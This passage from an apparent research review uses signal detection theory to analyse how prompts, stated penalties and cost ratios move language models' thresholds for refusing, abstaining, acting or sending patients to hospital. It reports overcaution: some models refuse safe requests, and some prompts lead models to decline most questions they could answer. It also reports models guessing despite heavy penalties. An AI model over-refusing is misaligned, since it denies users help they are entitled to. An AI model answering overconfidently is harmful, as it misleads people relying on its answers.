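The kind of prompt explained far more of the variation in the criterion (c) than in discriminability (d′), and the effect of clarity on d′ was not statistically significant. But partial eta squared leaves out the variation due to the other factors, which makes the effect of the prompts look larger. Going by the published F statistics, differences between models account for about 91% of all the variation in c, the kind of prompt for 2% and its clarity for 1%. An operator who wants a more cautious assistant may therefore gain more by switching models than by rewriting the prompt.

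"Refuse" prompts gave the lowest average criterion c, 0.302, and "answer" prompts the highest, 0.553. All 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" than under "answer". The shift is modest. For a model with the average d′ of about 2.37, going from the higher criterion to the lower one would raise refusals from 74% to 81% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones.

Discriminability (d′) changed a little. It averaged 2.46 under "answer" prompts, 2.28 under prompts to ask for clarification and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence. The largest of these gaps, 0.21, can't be compared directly with the gap of 0.25 in c because the two scales are different. Changing c by 0.25 with d′ fixed moves both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25, while changing d′ by 0.21 with c fixed moves each by only about 0.1, in opposite directions. On this common scale, the criterion moved a little over twice as far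 as discriminability. It also moved more consistently, since the differences in d′ varied in direction from model to model.

### Why clearer prompts raised refusal

Clearer prompts made models refuse more. The average criterion, c, fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with the most detailed ones, while sensitivity, d′, barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). In 12 of the 13 models, c was lower with the most detailed prompts than with the vague ones.

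The wording of the prompts suggests a reason. None of the 24 vague prompts contains the word "refuse" or "decline". One or both words appear in the explicit prompts of four of the eight families, and in the most detailed prompts of seven. Even the "answer" family, meant to make models more forthcoming, gains an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests. As the prompts became clearer, they also mentioned refusal more often, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

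All this detail didn't improve discriminability, possibly because a rule such as "if it is clearly harmful, refuse" specifies what to do once the model has judged a request harmful but gives little help with the judging. A model that mistakes a question about killing a computer process for a violent one will still do so with the rule in place. A prompt that explained which alarming phrases are usually innocent might help more, but most of the 72 prompts don't explain this.

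### How far to trust the refusal results

The three frontier models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were unsafe, so a single unsafe request could change a hit rate by about 12 points. These samples are too small to say much about any one frontier model. But the main finding, that the kind of prompt affects the criterion more than discriminability, holds without them. With only the ten open models, the kind of prompt had a partial eta squared of .360 for the criterion and .063 for discriminability, a wider gap than with all 13 models.

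The labels are a bigger worry. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, classified the replies without seeing the requests. It judged each reply three times, and another automated step settled most disagreements. One person then checked 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with 69% of the final labels. Agreement was higher for refusals, at 18 of 21. But the person classed 27 replies as safe help, meaning the model held something back and offered an alternative, and only 5 of these had the same automated label. Another 6 were labelled as refusals and 15 as compliance. Nobody did a similar check for the ten open models.

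The analysis also counts any reply to a dangerous request other than a refusal as a miss, even if the model asks what the user has in mind. Prompts to ask for clarification raised the share of replies that did so from 32% to 47% across the whole study, which included requests outside the safety analysis. With these prompts, d′ may therefore have been slightly lower because questions replaced some refusals, rather than because the models became worse at recognising harm.

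### Warning that one answer is risky

A warning about risk fits signal detection theory better, since it implies that one error is worse than the other. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, added such warnings to three simple tasks. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Depending on the condition, the prompt described one answer as high-risk, described the other that way, or didn't mention risk. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 each judged 20,000 sentences per condition in the first task and 10,000 in the other two.

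In this experiment, the criterion c is negative when a model leans towards the second answer and positive when it leans towards the first. In every task, GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 when the first answer was risky and above 0.6 when the second was, so it leaned away from the risky answer each time. On the sentiment task, where d′ was above 3, a criterion of 0.6 means treating one error as at least exp(0.6 × 3), or about six, times as bad as the other, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative sentences.

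The other two models' criteria shifted less consistently. DeepSeek's didn't change significantly on the missing-word task when the warning was about the first answer, and Mistral's didn't change significantly on the speech task when the warning was about the second. In three more comparisons with the unwarned condition, the shift was statistically significant but possibly too small to matter. GPT-5 ran with its default reasoning and DeepSeek with reasoning off, so the difference between them may come more from reasoning than from the models themselves.

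Servajean and Servajean compared three pairs of conditions across three models and three tasks, making 27 comparisons. They counted a difference as real only if it was statistically significant and clearly larger than 0.1. By that standard, the criterion changed in 22 comparisons and discriminability (d′) in 4. This strongly supports the claim that such instructions act mainly on the criterion, and with so many trials, they are unlikely to have missed large changes in d′.

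Some of the four exceptions are large. On the speech task, DeepSeek's d′ differed by 13% between the two warnings, and GPT-5's changed by 18% when the second answer was risky. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ under the warning about the first answer differed by 41% from its value with no warning and by 37% from its value under the opposite warning.

Some of this could be an artefact of unequal spreads. With a slope of 0.6, moving c from −0.6 to 0.6 would by itself change the calculated d′ by 0.6. But if unequal spreads were the cause, d′ should change steadily as the criterion moves from one side to the other. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ showed no clear difference between no warning and a warning about the second answer, and differed clearly only under the warning about the first. That warning may have changed how GPT-5 examined the sentences, for example by making it reason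 for longer, though Servajean and Servajean did not test this.

### Telling an agent to act, or to ask first

A model's caution has more concrete consequences when it can place orders or delete files. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a well-known test of tool use. Some of its tasks come in two versions, identical except that one lacks something the model needs. For example, a user might ask the model to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company. The model should act on the complete request and ask about the incomplete one.

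Liu and Han found 223 such pairs in which the requested action would change something, and recorded whether the model attempted that kind of change. They then repeated the test with an added instruction, which they call one line, although both versions run to several sentences. They told GPT-5.4 to act immediately, without asking questions or refusing, "as long as you have enough information to proceed". They gave Gemma 4 31B the opposite instruction, to check that it had everything it needed and to ask instead of guessing.

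In the table, a hit is acting on a complete request and a false alarm is acting on an incomplete one, so a lower c means the model acts more readily. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and added instruction | Acted on complete requests | Acted on incomplete requests | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 83.4% | 22.0% | 80.7% | 1.74 | −0.10 |
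| GPT-5.4, act | 97.8% | 34.1% | 81.8% | 2.42 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, none | 97.8% | 40.8% | 78.5% | 2.25 | −0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ask first | 95.1% | 29.1% | 83.0% | 2.21 | −0.55 |

The instruction to act had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's accuracy (+1.1 points, 95% CI −2.5 to +4.8), while the instruction to ask first improved Gemma's (+4.5 points, 95% CI 1.8 to 7.1). The signal detection measures show almost the opposite pattern. Gemma's discriminability hardly changed, so its accuracy seems to have improved because its threshold moved. Gemma had been far too ready to act, and the instruction brought it closer to neutral.

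GPT-5.4 is a harder case for the view that prompts move only the decision threshold. Liu and Han interpret its result as the instruction pushing the model towards acting by about the same amount on both kinds of request, so that the gain and the loss cancelled. The increases were similar in percentage points, at 14 and 12, but the rise from 83% to 98% on complete requests takes a much bigger shift on the underlying evidence scale than the rise from 22% to 34% on incomplete ones. If only the threshold had moved, a model that acted on 34% of the incomplete requests should have acted on about 91% of the complete ones, not 98%.

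The apparent gain in d′ is uncertain because the 98% is based on only five complete requests where GPT-5.4 held back. With ten, d′ would have been 2.11 instead of 2.42. Unequal spreads are an unlikely explanation for the gain, since they would require a slope of nearly 3, and the slopes Cacioli measured in other models were all below 1. The instruction's wording is a more plausible explanation. It made acting depend on having enough information, which is what separates the two kinds of request. It also ruled out refusals, so it may have removed some hesitation unrelated to missing information.

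So the claim holds only in a weaker form: ordinary instructions move the criterion more than discriminability, but sometimes they move both. Laubrock reached a similar conclusion using prompts that stated a base rate, where the separation held "approximately". An instruction is most likely to raise d′ when it tells the model what evidence to look for, but even that doesn't always work. Gemma's instruction was at least as specific about missing information and did not change d′.

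No model received both instructions, so the difference could have come from the wording or the model. Each request also ran only once per condition.

The leaderboard's official score is a misleading guide for tuning a prompt, because the scorer skips the turn on which the model should ask. Telling GPT-5.4 to act raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, mostly because the model kept working through later turns where it had previously stopped. Gemma's decisions improved, but its official score did not rise significantly in any of the four categories.

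### When a shift helps

Caution helped Gemma because the model began too ready to act. It would hurt a model that was already too hesitant.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, provide a clear example with three small models. The models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Some prompts drew attention to one of these relations. The results for Mistral 7B were:

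| The prompt stressed | "Follows" cases found | "Contradicts" cases found | "Neither" cases found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 91% | 19% | 77% | 62% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 45% | 78% | 71% |
| Uncertainty | 58% | 1% | 96% | 52% |

With the neutral prompt, Mistral missed most contradictions. Stressing contradiction corrected this and raised accuracy by 9 points. Stressing uncertainty, which amounts to asking for caution, made the model answer "neither" more often, though it already gave that answer readily, and lowered accuracy by 10 points. Across the three models, stressing a relation helped the model find a larger share of that relation's cases in 8 of 9 comparisons, but accuracy rose in some and fell in others. Kim and colleagues did not calculate d′, and they tried only one wording of each prompt, so other wordings might have had different effects.

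Dong and colleagues saw the same pattern when they shifted the criterion by altering activations instead of the prompt. On five benchmarks, they pushed five models towards acting, and accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations. When they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, only one combination got worse. A developer could similarly choose between a bolder and a more cautious prompt by first measuring hits and false alarms on a small labelled sample.

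### How people respond to the same request

People, like language models, respond unevenly to requests for caution. Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, had 39 people study faces and then pick them out from new ones, in ten sessions over six weeks. A correct answer earned 5 cents. In some blocks a false alarm cost 10 cents and a miss nothing, in others the reverse, and participants knew which error was penalized.

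The criterion differed by about 2.0 on average between the two kinds of block, but some people shifted much further and others barely at all, even by the tenth session. These tendencies were stable, with a typical correlation of 0.75 between one session and the next. In a later experiment with 172 people, those who shifted a lot in a memory task also tended to do so when looking for a person in a picture, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.78 in two sessions. Their discriminability was almost uncorrelated between the two tasks.

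GPT-5's criterion moved by more than 1.2 between the two risk warnings. People's criterion moved by about 1.3 on average when Layher and colleagues told them that either 25% or 75% of the faces would be ones they had seen before. The comparison is loose because the ideal shift is larger when the cases are harder to tell apart. For the faces and payoffs in the first experiment, the ideal shift under signal detection theory was roughly 5.4 when people had seen each face once and 2.5 when they had seen it five times. People shifted by about 2.0 on average in both cases, which was less than the ideal and showed little adjustment for difficulty.

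Layher and colleagues think that people who barely shifted their criterion were unwilling rather than unable to shift it. When asked to rate their confidence, the same people tended to report high confidence only when the evidence was very strong, so they could apply a strict criterion. Personality, self-reported motivation and tests of memory and self-control did not explain who shifted.

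## Why do some models ignore a stated penalty?

Unlike an instruction such as "be safety-first", a stated penalty determines how far the threshold should move. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is high enough for answering to raise its expected score. If a prompt raises the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 9, a model that follows it should stop answering questions where it estimates its chance of being right at between 50% and 90%. In several studies, models hardly changed their behaviour, and the researchers give different explanations.

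### The case for stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame such guessing partly on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".

Other researchers had already proposed deducting points for wrong answers, but most left the penalty out of the prompt. Kalai and colleagues object that a hidden penalty can't identify a single best model, because higher penalties favor more cautious models. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can score best at every threshold by adjusting to it. The exact number then matters less, which helps because the harm from a wrong answer depends on the application and developers would struggle to agree on one figure. Some exams, such as India's JEE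 and older versions of the American SAT, have also announced their penalties, so students could work out when to guess.

Kalai and colleagues want models to show "behavioral calibration", which means giving the most useful reply in which the model is at least t confident. The model doesn't have to report a probability, and an evaluator can check for this behaviour by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. In 2025 they left open whether any existing model behaved like this.

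They tried the rule on four frontier models in a 2026 article, using all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Moon reports that all four abstained more as t rose, but that each would have scored better by abstaining on everything:

| Model | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
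| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

The score is the share of right answers minus the penalty times the share of wrong ones. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 means it got at least 17% of the questions wrong. Even Claude Opus 4.5 got at least 11% wrong. A model that answered only when it actually had a 90% chance of being right would get no more than about 10% wrong.

These models moved in the right direction, so they did not ignore the rule, and overconfidence alone could explain their low scores. Four small open models that Moon tested on 200 similar questions are a clearer case of the rule having no effect. From t = 0.75 to t = 0.9, their abstention rates changed by −3 to +1.5 percentage points, and none rose detectably.

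### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang and colleagues found the same flat response in larger models. Their framework, RiskEval, gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for the reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt also asks for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which moves the ideal threshold from 9% to 99%.

They tested ten models released in 2025 on three benchmarks: GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that these models mostly got wrong. Two of their measures compare a model's decisions with its stated confidence, c. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model followed the rule

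answer if c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

Normalised regret is the average distance between the model's confidence, c, and the threshold, counting only the questions on which the model broke the rule. Suppose a model answers with 67% confidence when a wrong answer loses 10 points. Its expected score is 0.67 − 0.33 × 10, or −2.63. Dividing the loss of 2.63 by 1 + λ, which is 11 here, gives 0.24, the same as the distance from 67% to the threshold of 91%.

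The models answered almost everything at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed either. Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if someone had applied the rule to the stated confidence afterwards. These are results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, with scores also divided by 1 + λ:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied afterwards |
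|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.03 | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.17 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | 0.16 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | −0.69 | −0.00 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can report their uncertainty but lack the "strategic agency" to act on it when errors are heavily penalized. Adding an instruction for the models to use their confidence changed almost nothing, so the researchers attribute the rigidity to "deeper behavioral priors favoring always answering".

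The flat abstention rate is convincing, but the other measures are easy to misread. If a model answers everything, its policy consistency is the share of questions on which its stated confidence passes the threshold. Qwen3-Next has the highest consistency and the lowest regret of these five because it is so overconfident, yet its own decisions earn the lowest score. GPT-5 nano looks far less consistent because it reports lower confidence.

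The gains from applying the rule are also weaker evidence that stated confidence is useful than they first appear. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have beaten the rule. Much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions, regardless of how good the confidence estimates were. The GPQA Diamond results are better evidence. Averaged over all penalties, the rule raised every model's score on that benchmark, by 0.02 to 0.16, and nine of the ten ended above zero.

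Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not be what its decision depends on. Results from Kumaran and colleagues make this a serious possibility, since their models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with confidence calculated from the answer probabilities. RiskEval's prompt also asks for a "best answer" at every penalty, which may encourage models to answer.

### The reply matters more than the number

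Moon's experiments separate the effect of a threshold from the effect of offering a way to abstain. Moon tested 12 open checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three from each of the OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 recipes. The prompts use Kalai and colleagues' later rule, under which an abstention earns t. In half of the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

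At t = 0.75, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% CI 0.4 to 1.2). Without it, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, even though the rule requires more abstention as t rises.

| Model | "I abstain" line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
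| Mean of 12 checkpoints | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

A model that already abstains on 93% of the questions at t = 0.5 can't abstain much more at t = 0.9. But Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 and two others among the eight further models that Moon tested could have abstained much more often, and none of the four raised its abstention rate by more than 3.4 percentage points. Applying a threshold outside the 12 checkpoints, to recalibrated estimates of their accuracy, would have raised abstention from 54% to 96% on the same questions.

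The extra line also made the models decline many questions they could have answered. They answered only 7% to 9% of the questions and got 81% to 84% of those right. When instructed never to abstain, they got about 47% of all the questions right.

Moon then kept the threshold at 0.75 and changed other parts of the wording:

| Wording | Reply it spells out | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | None | 9% |
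| A shorter rule: answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | None | 10% |
| The rule as it stands | None | 20% |
| A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer | "I don't know" | 24% |
| A reward of 0.75 points for not answering | "I don't know" | 35% |
| No threshold, only permission to admit not knowing | "I don't know" | 55% |
| The rule with the extra line | "I abstain" | 91% |

The wordings that spell out a reply produced more abstention than those that don't, although the gap between 20% and 24% is small. The word "abstain" is not enough by itself, since the original rule contains it twice. Moon's extra line both names a reply and restricts the format, and no condition fully separates the two effects. Naming the reply is the more likely cause, because a request for brevity lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know" raised it without restricting the format.

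The models' replies under the original rule support this. At t = 0.75, at most 0.5% of replies from any OLMo 2, Tulu 3 or SmolLM3 checkpoint opened by declining to answer. Most of the abstentions counted for these models were replies that another language model judged to contain no real attempt at an answer.

### Decisions that fit no fixed belief

A flat abstention rate doesn't prove that a model broke the rule. If the model estimates that its chance of being right is below 50% on nearly every question, it should decline nearly everything at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Moon points out that the results with the "I abstain" line mostly fit this explanation. OLMo 3's final checkpoint would have to have estimated its chance at below 50% on 483 of 500 questions. That would be too pessimistic, but not absurdly so, since it got only 32% of those questions right when it had to answer.

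Without the line, individual decisions rule out this defence for many questions. Suppose a model declines a question at t = 0.5 but answers it at t = 0.9. Under the rule, declining means that it puts its chance of being right below 50%, and answering means that it puts the same chance above 90%, so no single belief fits both decisions. With the five thresholds Moon used (0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99), a model can answer or decline a question in 32 patterns. Only six fit a fixed belief: it declines throughout, answers throughout, or switches once from answering to declining as the threshold rises.

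On average, 13.5% of a checkpoint's questions had one of the other 26 patterns, which a consistent rule could not produce. The share ranged from 1.4% for an OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1% for the final OLMo 3 checkpoint. A model that randomly declined 70% of the questions at each threshold, roughly OLMo 3's rate, would produce one of these patterns on 71% of them. OLMo 3's decisions were therefore more consistent than chance but far from following a consistent rule. The low figure for OLMo 2 is weak evidence of consistency, because a model that answers nearly every question has few opportunities to produce an inconsistent pattern.

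The check assumes that the threshold in the prompt doesn't change the model's beliefs. But a demand for 99% certainty might change the probability the model assigns to its answer, and the experiment can't rule this out. Small changes in a prompt can also change a decision that was nearly even. Moon therefore treats these percentages as the share of decisions inconsistent with fixed beliefs, not as a failure rate.

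### Payoffs that make every answer a mistake

Under some scoring rules, a model should refuse to answer however likely it is to be right. These rules test whether a model responds to a stated penalty without requiring it to know its own accuracy. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) included one such rule in its tests of six models from 2024, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A wrong answer lost a point, while a correct answer and a refusal both scored 0. On the GPQA science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time.

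When Wu and colleagues replaced the question with a plain gamble among four options under the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time, so they could work out the right choice from the numbers alone. Wu and colleagues suggest a failure of compositional generalisation, meaning that the models can separately answer questions, estimate confidence and calculate an expected score, but don't combine these skills.

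They tested this by splitting the task into three separate prompts, one for each skill, and passing each result on to the next. With 1 point for a correct answer and 8 off for a wrong one, the average scores on GPQA were:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mention of the scoring | −3.66 |
| Scoring stated | −3.47 |
| Scoring stated, with the three steps in one prompt | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | −1.31 |

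Telling the models how answers were scored raised their scores by about as much as avoiding two or three wrong answers per hundred questions. Using separate prompts raised scores by over ten times as much, though refusing every question would still have scored higher. When the penalty for wrong answers was small, separate prompts lowered the average score because the models refused questions they should have attempted.

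A model can misjudge a penalty when it doesn't calculate the expected score. Two sample replies both start from a confidence of 95% and a penalty of 8 points. One gives the expected score as 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and concludes that the model should answer. The other includes no calculation and concludes from the size of the penalty that the risk outweighs the gain.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty. Their prompts ask for a stated confidence and announce payoffs for a correct answer, a wrong one and "I don't know". With their usual payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 0.7. After every abstention they made the model guess, which shows whether it had declined a question it would have got right. This makes it possible to calculate d′ and c from their published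 rates. In the table, a hit is declining a question the model would have got wrong and a false alarm is declining one it would have got right, so a lower c means that the model declines more readily. The results are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer only above | Answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 1.23 | 0.66 |
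| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1% | 75% | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 43% | 1.22 | −0.15 |

(The paper prints a coverage of 56% in the first row, but its other figures for that row imply 69%. The 56% belongs to a prompt with extra guidance.)

Multiplying the penalty by 100 should have made GPT-5 mini abstain on almost every question, but it had no visible effect. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions, even though each answer scored at least 39 points less than abstaining would have. Discriminability barely changed across the four conditions, so where the payoffs had an effect, they moved the decision threshold.

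Other parts of the prompt had more influence than the penalty. Five general principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence, cut the share of questions answered from 68% to 56%. The principles did not improve the model's ability to pick out its errors, since d′ was 1.23 without them and 1.22 with them. Zong and colleagues credit them with better targeted abstention because the share of would-be errors that the model declined, minus the share of would-be correct answers that it declined, rose from 0.38 to 0.44. That difference rose because the principles moved the criterion closer to the midpoint, where the difference is largest.

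GPT-5 mini was also among the models that hardly ever abstained in RiskEval, where abstaining earned 0. The questions and prompts were different, so the reward alone may not explain the contrast. Still, the model's tendency to answer is clearly not fixed. The effect of the abstention reward seems to conflict with Moon's results, since t in Moon's rule is the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns something matters more than how much it earns. The jump from 0.4 to 40 shows that the amount can matter too, at least when it is extreme.

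### A missing probability or an unused one?

A model with no usable estimate of its accuracy could appear to ignore the penalty. If it estimated a 95% chance of being right on every question, it would comply with any threshold up to 0.95 by answering everything. Many of Moon's checkpoints seem to fit this pattern. Eight of the 12 stated at least 90% confidence in more than nine in ten of their answers, while the checkpoints were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions.

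Yet the decisions can't rest on those stated confidences. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint stated at least 90% confidence for 93% of its answers, but then declined 97% of the questions at a threshold of 50% once the prompt named the reply. The checkpoints also had some better information than their stated confidences. When Moon asked them separately whether an answer was true, they gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones in 66% to 83% of comparisons.

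Poor estimates of the probability of being right surely explain part of the low scores, including those of the four frontier models. They can't explain why models answered in the two experiments where answering could never beat abstaining, whatever that probability was. To choose correctly there, GPT-5 mini and the six older models only needed to notice this about the payoffs.

This suggests that the models have a probability but don't compare it with the threshold. RiskEval's models first had to work out the threshold from a penalty, but difficulty with that step can't fully explain the failure. Moon's 12 checkpoints barely responded to a threshold stated directly in the prompt, even when the prompt also gave the probability that the answer was correct. The larger models succeeded at the plain gamble, which suggests that they can make the comparison but often fail to apply it while also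 answering a question. The failure isn't universal, because all four of Kumaran and colleagues' models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The best explanation for Moon's small models is that they respond only to the wording. The extra line raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Adding a rule raised it to over 90%, but the threshold in the rule made no difference. Zong and colleagues found similar jumps when they told models to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of questions answered fell from 96% to 0.2% in Llama 3 8B, from 97% to 29% in GPT-5 mini, and from almost 100% to 70% in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But naming a reply doesn't always raise abstention. RiskEval's scoring rule named "ABSTAIN", and the models tested hardly used it.

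### Does training teach models to answer anyway?

Wang and colleagues' explanation, that models have a built-in preference for answering, fits Kalai and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks reward guessing. Such benchmarks could explain why so many models answer nearly everything by default. The preference could also hide a real response to the penalty. RiskEval counted replies, so its results would not show the effect of a penalty that made abstaining more likely than before but still less likely than answering.

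The preference can't be very rigid, though, if a single sentence makes Llama 3 8B decline almost everything. Moon's checkpoints also provide little evidence that the later stages of post-training create it. Under the original rule at t = 0.75, OLMo 3 abstained on 48% of the questions after instruction tuning and on 70% after preference optimization. The rate stayed at 70% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage that most directly rewards correct answers. For the other three recipes, the rate stayed between 3% and 12% throughout. The preference may come from earlier training, or reinforcement learning on other kinds of task may not carry over to factual questions.

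A narrower version of the training explanation fits these results better. Ordinary training data rarely make the right reply depend on a stated threshold, so a model could learn to react strongly to permission to say "I don't know" without learning to respond differently to thresholds of 50% and 90%. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, because nobody has compared models whose training differed only in whether the stated threshold changed the correct reply.

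## When do models follow a stated threshold?

GPT-5 mini answered almost everything in RiskEval, whatever the stated penalty. But when a prompt stated how heavily to weigh each of two medical errors and the model could reason before deciding, it adjusted its decisions much as instructed. A number in a prompt can therefore move a threshold, though it remains unclear what was different about the experiments that found no effect.

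### Sending patients to the emergency department

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested whether models adjust their medical advice when told how serious different errors are. They used 78 written clinical cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. Each case has 16 versions, which differ in details such as the patient's race and sex, for a total of 1,248.

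Each model received two questions in separate conversations. The first asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and did not mention costs. The second asked for a YES or NO decision on going to the emergency department. Some decision prompts also stated the costs, such as 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and told the model to minimise the expected cost.

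If a missed emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the medical rule for treating a patient sets the threshold for sending the patient in at a 1/(1 + R) probability of an emergency. The seven stated ratios ranged from 1:100 to 100:1, which lowers the threshold from 99% to 1%.

To recover the ratio that a model actually used, the researchers related its decisions to its own stated probabilities with a logistic model. In its simplest form, this is

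P(send) = σ(a × p − b × (1 − p))

where p is the model's stated probability, and a and b stand for the costs of a missed emergency and an unnecessary visit. The curve crosses one half at p = b/(a + b), so the crossing gives the ratio a/b. If a model told to use a ratio of 10 starts sending patients at a probability of 20% instead of 9%, its implied ratio is 4.

This tests threshold compliance almost directly, because it compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities rather than with the right answers. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, but this comparison doesn't penalize them for that.

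The method assumes that stating the costs leaves the probability unchanged. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, checked this in an earlier study of medical diagnosis. They asked for the probabilities again with the costs in the prompt and recovered very similar ratios. The triage study used different models and cases, so this check supports the assumption there but doesn't prove it.

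### Which models followed the costs

The triage study tested six models at three reasoning settings each. With reasoning on, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and the two DeepSeek V4 models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even at its lowest setting. With reasoning off or at the minimum, GPT-5 mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved their thresholds in the right direction at every setting, but by too little, especially at the most extreme ratios. Part of this shortfall could come from the measurement. A ratio of 100 puts the threshold at 1%, and a model that never states a probability that low can comply only by sending everyone. Its exact threshold then can't be determined from its decisions, although it must be low.

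Yamin and colleagues also stated the threshold itself, at five values from 9% to 91%, and got similar results. Most configurations without reasoning kept a fairly low threshold even when told to send the patient only if the probability was at least 91%. Difficulty converting costs into a threshold therefore can't explain why they failed to follow the costs.

The prompts required the decision "with no other text", so a model without reasoning had to estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold in one step, without writing anything down. This makes the experiment a good test of the difference between deciding immediately and working the problem out first, but a harsh test of models that don't reason by default, because in ordinary use they could write out their working in the reply.

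Models followed stated thresholds less reliably in the earlier diagnosis study, which used four diagnostic problems and offered a third action, deferring the decision. GPT-5 with high reasoning most often came close to the target, moving between 80% and 120% of the way from its default ratio to the stated one. With minimal reasoning, it most often moved in the right direction but not far enough. It moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1 moved in the wrong direction more often than any other model, although it reasons before answering.

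### Where models draw the line when nobody states the costs

In the original test, ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. With high reasoning and no stated costs, the other model families in Yamin and colleagues' comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients unnecessarily. All the models ranked the cases well, with areas under the curve of 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's failure came from an unstated preference against sending people to hospital.

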